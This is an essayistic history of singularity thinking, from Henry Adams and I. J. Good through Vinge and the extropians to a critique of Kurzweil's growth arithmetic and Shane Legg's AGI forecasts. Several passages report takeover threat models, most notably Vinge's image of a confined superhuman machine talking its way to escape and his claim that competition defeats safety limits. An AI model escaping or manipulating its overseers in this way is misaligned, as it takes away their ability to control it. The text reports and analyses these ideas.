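# Silicon Valley's beliefs about AI and their debt to Kurzweil's singularity

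## The idea of a singularity before Kurzweil

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change, driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too deep for present-day humans to follow. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, popularized the idea with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he dated it to the mid-2040s. Many of the people who build, fund or warn about artificial intelligence in Silicon Valley now hold some version of it, though they differ over whether it would be a triumph or a catastrophe, and a good number avoid the word "singularity". Kurzweil is the idea's best-known exponent, but historians, mathematicians and novelists had been developing it for a century when his book appeared, and some of today's believers took it directly from those earlier writers.

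### From coal to ultraintelligent machines

The American historian Henry Adams measured progress by coal output. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, he estimated that the world's coal output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, while the power obtained from each ton had risen three or four times. He checked this rate against the power of ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure for each earlier decade gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough. He had no statistics for the years before 1820, so he guessed, arguing that the exact doubling time mattered little once a reader accepted that progress was accelerating. He concluded that an American living in 2000 would control unlimited power, and that another generation of such growth would require "a new social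 mind". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that by 1909 he expected the curve of progress to look like a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. His argument rested on sixty years of a single data series and relied heavily on analogy with comets. It also concerned energy, and Adams had no concept of thinking machines.

The word "singularity" came from mathematics. In the function 1/(*T* − *t*), each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the value grows without limit as the time *t* approaches the date *T*. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. A quantity that doubles every ten years never reaches one, because it has a finite value on every date, however large it becomes. John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, seems to have imagined something similar to a singularity in history. His friend Ulam (1958), in *John von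 Neumann*, an obituary for the American Mathematical Society, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

Later writers have relied heavily on that sentence. It is Ulam's paraphrase of a conversation he did not date, and Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft of the tribute in haste. The sentence is good evidence that the word was in circulation by the 1950s but poor evidence of a theory, since it offers no mechanism and doesn't mention intelligent machines.

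Muehlhauser (2012) notes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that Alan Turing was already saying in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, proposed a mechanism. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) suggested that a sufficiently good machine could be set to design a better one, which would lead to an "explosion". He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race.

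In a 1965 paper, Good turned the idea into a short argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do better still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. The argument works only if each improvement makes the next one achievable. If the design problems get harder faster than the designers get cleverer, the process slows down and there is no explosion.

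Later writers tend to quote Good's conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humanity need ever make, but leave out his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the film-maker James Barrat, includes this condition and also reports that Good came to doubt the opening claim of his 1965 paper, that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In autobiographical notes from 1998, which he never read out in public, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

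Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, looked forward to the future that Good came to dread. As a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, he worked on a robot that could see. He found that full stereo matching of two camera images took his computer hours, while human vision does far more every tenth of a second. He inferred that humanlike machines needed about a million times more computing power, and that falling prices would eventually make it affordable. His 1988 book, *Mind Children*, forecast that a ten-thousand-dollar personal computer would achieve humanlike performance in forty years. A decade later, in the preface to his next book, Moravec (1998) again predicted humanlike performance in forty years, but from a thousand-dollar computer.

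*Mind Children* also describes a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" have taken its place. Moravec did not regard this as oblivion, because he saw such machines as our children, and children succeed their parents. A critical essay in *The New Atlantis*, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, opens with the same passage and treats it as part of a project to make human beings extinct. Both readings are fair to the text. They differ on whether humanity survives if its successors carry on human culture without human bodies.

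### Vinge's argument

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, gave "singularity" its present meaning. He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he had first used the word on a panel at an AI conference in 1982. He then wrote a short piece for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge compared the arrival of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, which nobody outside can see into. He was partly complaining as a novelist. An author setting a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for readers to follow.

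*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, made the full case for a singularity. Vinge began with the acceleration of technological progress. Computer hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, and largely for that reason he expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. This intelligence might be a computer that "wakes up", a large computer network that does the same, people joined so closely to computers that they count as superhuman, or people with biologically improved brains.

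Vinge argued that once a greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will speed up and could produce a still greater intelligence in even less time. He compared this to evolution. Natural selection tests each design by letting animals live or die, while humans can run the test in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations far faster than we do would be roughly as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals.

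Vinge also argued that competition makes it impossible to stop the research. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids the research only ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought the same pressure would defeat attempts to make the machines safe. Rules strict enough to protect us would also make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and people in competition would choose the rivals. He didn't trust physical confinement either. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to escape.

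Fisher and Severini identify the claim about competition as the new element in Vinge's 1993 argument. They also read him as holding that the transformation is inevitable, which slightly overstates his view. He claimed that if the singularity can happen, it will, but he conceded that it might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress in hardware would level off before any machine woke up. He later gave a talk on the possibility that the singularity would not happen. His argument that it will happen if it can depends mostly on the claim about competition, which is also the step with the least support. His one example of a ban on thinking machines comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and he did not examine any real case in which governments had tried to hold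 back a technology.

Vinge thought the new era could be "pretty bad", and named the physical extinction of humanity as one possibility. He could imagine worse, such as human-equivalent minds kept as components inside larger ones, and said he would rather contemplate these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building artificial minds, but he was no longer sure, because enhanced individuals might form a sinister elite and would carry an evolutionary inheritance of deadly competition. Fear of the singularity is therefore as old as the argument that it will happen, and did not begin as a reaction to Kurzweil's optimism.

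### The extropians

In the same years a small movement was much more optimistic. Transhumanism holds that humans may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. The biologist Julian Huxley had popularised the word in 1957, but transhumanists began to organise and socialise in California in the late 1980s. The British-born philosopher Max More and a lawyer with the pen name Tom Morrow launched the journal *Extropy* in 1988. They coined the title as the opposite of entropy, to stand for growing intelligence, order and vitality. In the early 1990s More listed five Extropian Principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last is the libertarian one, expressing the view, familiar from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that people coordinate better through markets and voluntary arrangements than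 under central direction.

The extropians' email list, which began in 1991, probably mattered more than the magazine. Subscribers argued about freezing the dead for later revival, copying minds into computers, digital money and artificial intelligence. Several of them later shaped debates about AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. Vinge's ideas circulated widely on the list. When the *New York Times* profiled him in *A Scientist's Art* (Hafner, 2001), a subscriber posted the whole article to the list so that nobody would have to register with the newspaper's website.

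Extropians read Vinge but did not always agree with him. An early extropian FAQ defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. On that definition, growth follows an S-shaped curve with the singularity at its midpoint, which is nearly the opposite of runaway growth.

### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several different predictions. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, Yudkowsky separated these predictions and distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one for each.

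*Accelerating change* is the view he attributed to Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so a forecaster can date future inventions with fair precision. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is an example of this view.

The *event horizon* is the original meaning of "singularity" and comes from Vinge. On this view, minds better than ours will make the future stranger than any number of new gadgets could. The strong version holds that we can't predict that future at all. To know where a chess computer will move, you would have to play as well as it does, and to know everything a superhuman mind might do, you would have to be as intelligent as it is.

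The third meaning is Good's *intelligence explosion*, which Yudkowsky himself defended. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process quickly reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

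The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Someone who forecasts 2099 by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of superhuman AI is predicting what, according to the event horizon claim, nobody can predict. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds take charge of it, which contradicts the intelligence explosion claim. People don't always fit neatly into Yudkowsky's scheme. Vinge's 1993 paper, for example, draws on all three ideas and even offers a date. But the distinction makes it possible to ask which singularity a person believes in and who they probably got it from.

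### How to show a debt

The best evidence that one thinker took an idea from another is an explicit acknowledgment. Vinge's forecast relies on the hardware curve in Moravec's *Mind Children*, and he cites the book for it. A citation alone is weaker evidence. Vinge's paper also quotes Good and von Neumann, but in a 2001 account reprinted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said he went looking for precursors when he wrote it. By the time he wrote the paper, he had been using the term for a decade, and he had sold a story about amplified intelligence in the 1960s. The quotations therefore show that Good and von Neumann preceded him, but not that he got the idea from them.

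A shared institution or mentor is weaker evidence of influence, because it shows only that an idea could have passed between people. Good and Turing talked about intelligent machines at Bletchley Park and probably influenced each other, but no one can say which ideas came from whom. Membership of the extropian mailing list is equally weak evidence.

Resemblance alone is the weakest evidence of influence. Adams sounds very much like a singularity theorist, yet he does not appear among Vinge's sources. People who thought about technical progress in the late twentieth century were looking at the same curves, and Vinge told Blaschke that they ran into the idea "for the most part independently".

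This matters because two groups can share a belief without either having taught it to the other. Those who learned about the singularity from Vinge, from Good or on the extropian list are Kurzweil's siblings and not his heirs. The institute that Yudkowsky helped to found is a case in point, although it was called the Singularity Institute for its first decade or so. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, begin from Good's 1965 proposal, and mention Vinge and Kurzweil as later authors who gave it another name. Kurzweil has elders of his own, too: a website that collects his writings carries Vinge's 1993 paper, under the title *What is the Singularity?*

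## What Kurzweil claims and what his argument assumes

Kurzweil came to the singularity through a business problem. In 1974 he started a company that worked on machine reading and speech synthesis, and he came to think that most inventions fail because they reach the market at the wrong time, even when the engineering works. An inventor therefore has to know what computers, memory and communications will be like several years ahead. Kurzweil built models to predict this, and in the 1980s he began to run them decades into the future. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes the singularity as the far end of these projections.

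Kurzweil illustrates the idea with a thousand scientists who are each a thousand times more intelligent than scientists today and think a thousand times faster. A calendar year would be like a millennium to them. They would use some of that time to make themselves even more intelligent and faster, and once they thought a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour.

### The law of accelerating returns

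In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) starts with biology. He argues that an evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones. The first cells took billions of years to evolve. DNA then gave evolution a way to record its results, and the major animal body plans appeared within tens of millions of years. *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. He believes technology speeds up in the same way, because each generation of tools helps to build the next. In a talk on the website Edge, he recalled that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire, while today's designers set some high-level parameters and leave a dozen levels of detail to the machine.

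Investment creates a second feedback loop. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it, and the growth rate itself increases. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth.

On this account, "order" accelerates. In *celebrating*, a web page that reprints three of his older essays, Kurzweil (2020) defines order as information that fits a purpose, which in biology is survival. More data does not mean more order, and a simple theory that replaces several complicated ones may increase order. But he gives order no unit, and his charts plot other things, such as prices, speeds and dates.

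Kurzweil describes the long exponential curve as a chain of S-curves. Each technology grows slowly, then rapidly, then levels off near its limit. As that limit approaches, investors and engineers put more effort into alternatives, and by the time the old method stalls, a successor is usually already in use in some niche. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum. By then transistors were selling well in portable radios, and computers switched to them.

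His argument depends heavily on this step. When a technology stalls, the reward for finding a successor rises, but physics may not allow one. Critics also object that exponential growth ends when resources run out, as it did for rabbits in Australia. Kurzweil replies that evolution draws on two nearly unlimited resources: its own accumulated order, which supplies better tools at each stage, and the variety of its surroundings, which supplies new options. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but does not expect that limit to constrain growth this century.

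### Forty-nine machines and a set of equations

His main evidence comes from computing. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil thought this measure was too narrow because designers also make computers faster in other ways. He instead plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many instructions per second they provided per $1,000, in constant dollars. They belong to five successive technologies, or "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, the only paradigm Moore's law covers.

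Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's points curved upward because the doubling time was shrinking. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He forecast that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, when the features of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide, and that three-dimensional circuits would then take over as the sixth paradigm. A long plateau in computing per dollar would therefore count against his argument, but the end of Moore's law alone would not.

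Kurzweil puts the two feedback loops into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *V* the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, *V* = *c*₁*W*, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*. Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, whose solution is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds the resources devoted to computing, *N*, which he assumes also grow exponentially. Knowledge now grows at a rate proportional to *N* times *V*, and the solution is an exponential whose exponent is itself exponential.

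Both results follow from his assumptions. The first level of growth appears because he assumed that twice the knowledge always yields knowledge twice as fast, and the second because he put exponentially growing resources into the model. The outcome changes if growth is instead proportional to *W* raised to some power *a* other than 1. If *a* is even slightly below 1, because discoveries get harder to make, knowledge grows only as a power of time. With *a* = ½, it grows as the square of time. If *a* is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite on a definite date, which would be a singularity in the mathematician's sense. Kurzweil considers this case but rejects it because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. His singularity is therefore not a mathematical one, since the curve stays finite on every date and is a rupture only for people who can't keep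 up with it.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil also claims that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. From this he concludes that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, which is his most quoted number, and that the first 100 years' worth will take only 25 years.

Both figures fit a simple calculation in which the rate of progress doubles every decade and each decade is counted entirely at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade, at twice the starting rate, yields 20 years of progress. The second, at four times, yields 40, and the next five years, at eight times, yield another 40, for a total of 100 years of progress in 25. Ten such decades yield 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. The same calculation gives about 10,000 years of progress in 90, the figure in the summary of a talk by Kurzweil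 (2005), in *Kurzweil's Law*.

This overstates the total, because a smoothly rising rate reaches double only at the end of the decade. With smooth growth, the progress made in *T* years is (10/ln 2) × (2^(*T*/10) − 1).

| Method of counting | Next 25 years | Next century | Twentieth century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decade at its closing rate | 100 | 20,460 | 20 |
| Smooth doubling | 67 | 14,800 | 14 |
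| Each decade at its opening rate | 50 | 10,230 | 10 |

*Years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.*

Whichever method he uses, the twenty-first century has 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth, which is consistent with his claim of "about one thousand times". But the same calculation would have worked in 1900. If the rate of progress was already doubling every decade, as his figure of 20 years for the twentieth century implies, that century contained 20,000 years of progress at the 1900 rate. People lived through it and still kept up with events, so a rupture does not follow from the number alone.

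The book also contains a shorter series, in which twenty years' worth of progress takes fourteen years and the next twenty years' worth takes seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, keeps halving the interval for fifteen rounds, until almost nothing is left, and calls the result absurd. Those intervals could never add up to more than 28 years, so progress would become infinite by 2028. But a rate that doubles every decade produces intervals of 12.5 years, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and so on, which shrink more and more slowly. Bess has refuted a curve that Kurzweil rejects in his own appendix, though Kurzweil's rounded numbers make the misreading easy.

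It is harder to say what Kurzweil's "years of progress" measure. *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), takes progress to mean the advance of knowledge, understanding or well-being. If that doubles every ten years, the decade from 1992 to 2002 saw as much progress as all the time before it since a million years BC. Kurzweil could answer that progress accelerated more slowly in the distant past, so more of it happened then. The objection still holds within the twentieth century, for which he assumes steady doubling. His figures make progress in the 1990s equal to that of the previous ninety years, which brought the aeroplane, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer.

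A columnist for TCS Daily (2005) used productivity as the measure of progress instead. If productivity was growing by 3.5 per cent a year in 2005, and that rate doubled each decade, it would reach 14 per cent in the decade to 2025, and an average income of $35,000 would rise to more than $250,000. American incomes stayed far below that. Computing per dollar does fit Kurzweil's claim, since on his own data it was doubling every year, but then his 20,000 years of progress apply only to computers, not to technology as a whole.

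Kurzweil measures progress by how long a "paradigm shift" takes. The printing press took about a century to spread, while the World Wide Web reached mass adoption within a decade of its inception. By this measure, 20,000 years of progress means as many shifts as would occur in 20,000 years at the rate of the year 2000. The number therefore depends on which events count as shifts, and on treating them all as equal. Kurzweil knows that lists of great events are subjective, so he combines fifteen of them, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", and finds the same smooth acceleration in the combined data. This makes the chart less dependent on one person's taste, but it still shows only when events happened, not how much they mattered.

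He also uses the figure to date particular inventions. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanoscale machines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they needed a hundred years of work at the current rate, and concluded that they would arrive in 25. Smooth doubling would give 30 years, but that difference matters much less than his assumption that this one line of research speeds up in step with progress in general. Fehlinger gives a counterexample in a mailing-list post, *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2000). A novel Robert Heinlein wrote in 1956 put household robots in 1970. On a curve Fehlinger fitted to Kurzweil's claim, the world had made roughly 350 years of progress at the 1956 rate by 2000, but Heinlein's robots had still not arrived.

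### The six epochs

Kurzweil places the law within a history of the universe, which he divides into six epochs according to where information is stored and processed. In the first epoch, that of physics and chemistry, atoms and molecules hold information in their structure. In the second, living things store it in DNA. In the third, DNA builds brains, which hold information in patterns of neural activity. In the fourth, human brains create technology, which holds it in hardware and software. Each epoch produces a capability that is then used to create the next epoch, a mechanism Kurzweil calls "indirection".

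In Kurzweil's account, the singularity begins with the fifth epoch, when technology masters the methods of biology, including human intelligence, and the two merge. In the sixth, intelligence spreads outward from Earth and reorganises matter and energy so that they compute as well as physics allows. He calls this the universe waking up.

Kurzweil also infers that we are probably alone in the universe, or at least the most advanced civilisation. He argues that a civilisation that discovers computing should need only a few centuries to start expanding at close to the speed of light. If there were millions of civilisations, many would be far ahead of ours, and we should have noticed them by now. This assumes that his growth curve is right. If growth usually levels off before a civilisation reaches the stars, we should expect to see no sign of others, even if many exist.

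Kurzweil bases his forecasts on the computing data and relies little on the epochs. The epochs matter because he uses them to present a trend in prices as a direction for history. He writes that the purpose of life is to evolve and that the singularity is the goal of our civilisation, though he insists that these are observations about the result and play no part in the prediction.

### Minds as patterns

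Kurzweil says that a computer needs hardware as powerful as the brain to match its intelligence, but that the hardware alone is not enough. He estimates the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Even a large error in this estimate would not change his forecast much. If the brain is a thousand times more complex than he thinks, the forecast is delayed by about nine years, and if it is a billion times more complex, by about 24. This holds only if computing keeps growing at the rate he projects.

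His favoured route to the software is to copy the brain's design. By around 2030, robots the size of blood cells, or "nanobots", would travel through the brain's capillaries and record every connection. He argues that the design can't be too complicated to copy, because the genome that specifies it fits into about 100 million bytes once the repetition is removed, and the rest of an adult brain's complexity comes from its contact with the world. As early evidence, he cites a San Diego experiment in which researchers wired electronic neurons into a network with neurons from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network settled into the same kind of stable pattern as a purely biological one. The experiment shows that engineers can imitate some neurons well enough for real ones to work with them, but not that they can imitate a whole brain. He also suggested that neural networks could learn by reading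 the world's books and articles, which is much closer to how companies later built large language models.

If a machine can run the brain's processes in general, it might also run those of a particular person. Kurzweil thinks of a person as a pattern. The particles in the body change within weeks, but their pattern persists, like the pattern water makes as it flows around a rock. In his view, a good enough scan would capture a person's pattern, and a computer could then run it, with backups, for as long as someone maintained the files.

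Kurzweil raises the main objection to this himself. If somebody scanned him in his sleep, started up the copy, and told him in the morning that his old body was no longer needed, he would object, since the copy is plainly someone else. But if surgeons replaced his neurons a few at a time, he would feel like himself after every operation. The end result is the same as copying him and destroying the original, which suggests that gradual replacement also kills him. Yet his body already replaces its particles all the time, and he leaves the puzzle unsolved. He also holds that no objective test can show whether a machine is conscious, and predicts only that people will come to believe machines that say they are. He describes this as a political prediction and not a philosophical argument. His hope of living on as software depends on the answers to both questions, though his forecast of intelligent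 machines does not.

### The merger and its dates

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines. The nanobots that scan the brain would later stay there, adding new connections and supplying virtual reality from inside the nervous system. Biological thinking has a fixed capacity, which he puts at 10²⁶ calculations per second for the whole human race, while the capacity of the machine part of human thinking would at least double every year. Most human thought would therefore eventually run on machines, and by 2100 the machine part would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence.

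Kurzweil still calls the result human, because the machines would descend from human designs and because he thinks our urge to go beyond our limits makes us human, not our biology. Hans Moravec had expected machines to replace us as our children, whereas Kurzweil expects us to turn into the machines. That difference depends partly on Kurzweil's definition of "human", which is broad enough to cover almost any successor that came out of human technology and kept growing.

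Kurzweil writes that the new intelligences will seem like devoted servants to people who refuse to merge with machines, and will need only a trivial part of their powers to meet every human wish. In a dialogue at the end of the book's first chapter, a woman called Molly worries that she will become a pet, or that someone will want the matter in her body for a better use. The character Ray answers that the whole biosphere takes up less than a millionth of the solar system's matter and energy, so preserving it would take almost none of the machines' resources. He compares this to people's efforts to preserve the rain forest today, and Molly replies that we have not done very well with it. Ray's argument shows that the machines could preserve us with few of their resources, but it assumes that they would want to.

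Kurzweil derives his dates from the computing curve. In the 2005 book, he expects supercomputers to match the brain's hardware by 2010, personal computers to do so about a decade later, and good software models of human intelligence to exist by the mid-2020s. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge who converses with it and a person cannot tell which is which. He dates the singularity to 2045, when he expects the machine intelligence created in one year to be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He kept the 2029 and 2045 dates in the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

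The sixteen years between the two dates distinguish Kurzweil's account from I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which self-improving machines leave human intellect far behind. Kurzweil also expects machines to redesign themselves faster and faster, but he thinks his formula already predicts this. People would eventually become too slow to sustain the acceleration, and self-improving machines would allow it to continue.

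### The exchange with Bill Joy

In the autumn of 1998 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle, who held that robots could not be conscious and that people would therefore never fuse with them. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his unease to that meeting. He was sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. He was most troubled by a passage Kurzweil had quoted, which described people drifting into dependence on machines until they no longer dared to switch them off. Joy learned only after reading it that its author was Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

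Joy worried mainly that engineered germs, nanobots and robots could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but these technologies might require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or individuals. He called for people to give up research in the most dangerous fields, a policy he called relinquishment.

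In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted most of Joy's premises but rejected his proposal to give up the dangerous technologies. He agreed that the dangers were real and feasible, and said that he had helped bring them to Joy's attention and often defended Joy against commentators who doubted that such technologies were feasible. But he argued that giving up biotechnology would mean telling millions of cancer patients that research into their treatment had stopped. Nanotechnology could not be cancelled like a single project, he argued, because miniaturisation in every industry leads to it, and a company or country that held back would ruin itself economically. A ban on broad fields would also drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would hold all the expertise.

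Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant limiting particular designs rather than whole fields of research. He thought engineers should agree not to build machines that can replicate in a natural environment, and that a replicating machine should have to get its instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. To address the risks, he also wanted regulation, defensive technologies and some surveillance.

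His main evidence that this would be enough was that defences had kept up with computer viruses. He put the damage from viruses at less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. Computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but Kurzweil thought this strengthened his case, because society would respond far more forcefully to a lethal threat. The analogy is weak because software companies learned to defend their systems by repairing the damage after many attacks had succeeded. An engineered plague might not leave time for that, however forcefully society responded.

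Kurzweil's reply also lists Joy's third danger, robots more intelligent than people that might not stay friendly, but then discusses only germs, nanobots and computer viruses. In the 2005 book he suggests that machine intelligence will develop within human society and reflect its values, so the best protection is for society to hold good ones. He never thought that people could stop such machines from arriving. In one of the reprinted essays he compares ethical debates to stones in a stream, which the water runs around. He expects machine intelligence to come from thousands of small steps, not from a single laboratory. Each step makes commercial sense, and no firm could refuse to take its next one and stay in business.

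### Six assumptions

Kurzweil's position combines six assumptions, and a person can hold some of them without the others.

1. *Technological progress grows at least exponentially.* New technologies carry the trend past the limits of old ones. Someone who accepts the growth so far may still expect it to level off, as the early extropian FAQ did.

2. *Intelligence is computation.* Any material will do if it runs the right process. Searle denied that such a machine would be conscious, which is a separate matter, since a machine might outthink people without feeling anything.

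3. *Technology continues biological evolution.* This gives history a direction and makes machine intelligence its next stage. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion works without it.

4. *Nobody can stop the process.* Vinge also thought that competition ruled out a halt. Joy thought that people could choose to give up whole fields of research, and should.

5. *The outcome will be good by default.* Kurzweil expects harm along the way and wants precautions, but he thinks that the benefits will outweigh the dangers if development simply continues. Good in his later years accepted the fourth assumption and rejected this one.

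6. *People will merge with their machines, and civilisation will remain human.* Without the merger, the same forecast describes a world in which people live alongside far more powerful minds, and depend on their goodwill.

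## Who took the idea from Kurzweil: the documented links

Shane Legg owes the clearest debt to Kurzweil of anyone in the AI industry, though he adopted only the first of these six assumptions, and in a modest form. He co-founded DeepMind, a London company that set out to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks). Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Legg has told two interviewers that his forecast for human-level AI came from reading Kurzweil.

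### Shane Legg's forecast

Legg was a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In October 2023 he told the podcaster Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he had come to believe its claims that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He inferred for himself that this growth would make algorithms that could use the computing power and data more valuable, giving researchers a growing incentive to find them. Each better algorithm would then make the data and computers more valuable and attract more investment. He also worked out that during the 2020s engineers should be able to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He expected big things to start happening then, and AGI to follow eventually.

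The loop resembles Kurzweil's account of investment. But Kurzweil hoped to get the software mainly by scanning the brain, while Legg expected people to discover algorithms because they had the computers and data to run them on. Legg did not use the six epochs, the merger with machines or the idea of a person as a pattern in his reasoning. He also did not assume that things would go well. In 2011 he ranked AI as the greatest existential risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He was unsure about an intelligence explosion, and thought that self-improvement beyond the human level might be very fast or might be impossible.

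According to a 2023 profile in TIME, Legg took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate in Switzerland. His thesis was called *Machine Super Intelligence*. In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis, a fellow researcher at University College London, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. This is a stated debt, because Legg himself connects the book to the forecast, and he acted on the forecast years before he had a company to promote.

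### How the forecast changed in the retelling

Legg told TIME that more than two decades earlier he had put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50 per cent, and that he had not changed his mind since. He gave a slightly different account in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post of 7 December 2009, where he wrote that he had been predicting 2025 for the previous ten years. He had just tried to make that prediction more precise by assigning probabilities to a range of years. The most likely year was still 2025, but the average was 2028 because he gave some weight to the 2030s.

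Legg later described his distribution as log-normal, with a longer tail on the late side, so its average is later than its even-odds year. If the curve starts at the end of 2009, a peak in 2025 and an average of 2028 put the even-odds year at about 2027. In 2011, an interviewer for LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded, asked him for the dates by which he was 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident, and he gave 2028 for 50 per cent.

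| Date of statement | Forecast for human-level AI | When he had first made it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Most likely 2025, average 2028 | About ten years earlier, as 2025 |
| 2010 | The same | 1999 |
| 2011 | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Not stated |
| September 2023 | 50% by 2028 | More than two decades earlier |
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | Around 2001 |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028, for "minimal AGI" | Not stated |

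*Legg's forecast as he stated it at different times.*

The middle of Legg's forecast hardly moved, which is unusual for a prediction this old, but the end of his range moved later. In 2009 he gave a 90 per cent chance that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. In 2011 he gave a 90 per cent chance that it would come by 2050.

He also defined the target more precisely. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. "Full AGI", which would also match the achievements of a Mozart or an Einstein, would come later, though within a decade. His 2009 phrase, "roughly human level AGI", could mean either. He now says perhaps he should have defined AGI when he proposed the term in the early 2000s, because others soon began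 using it in different senses.

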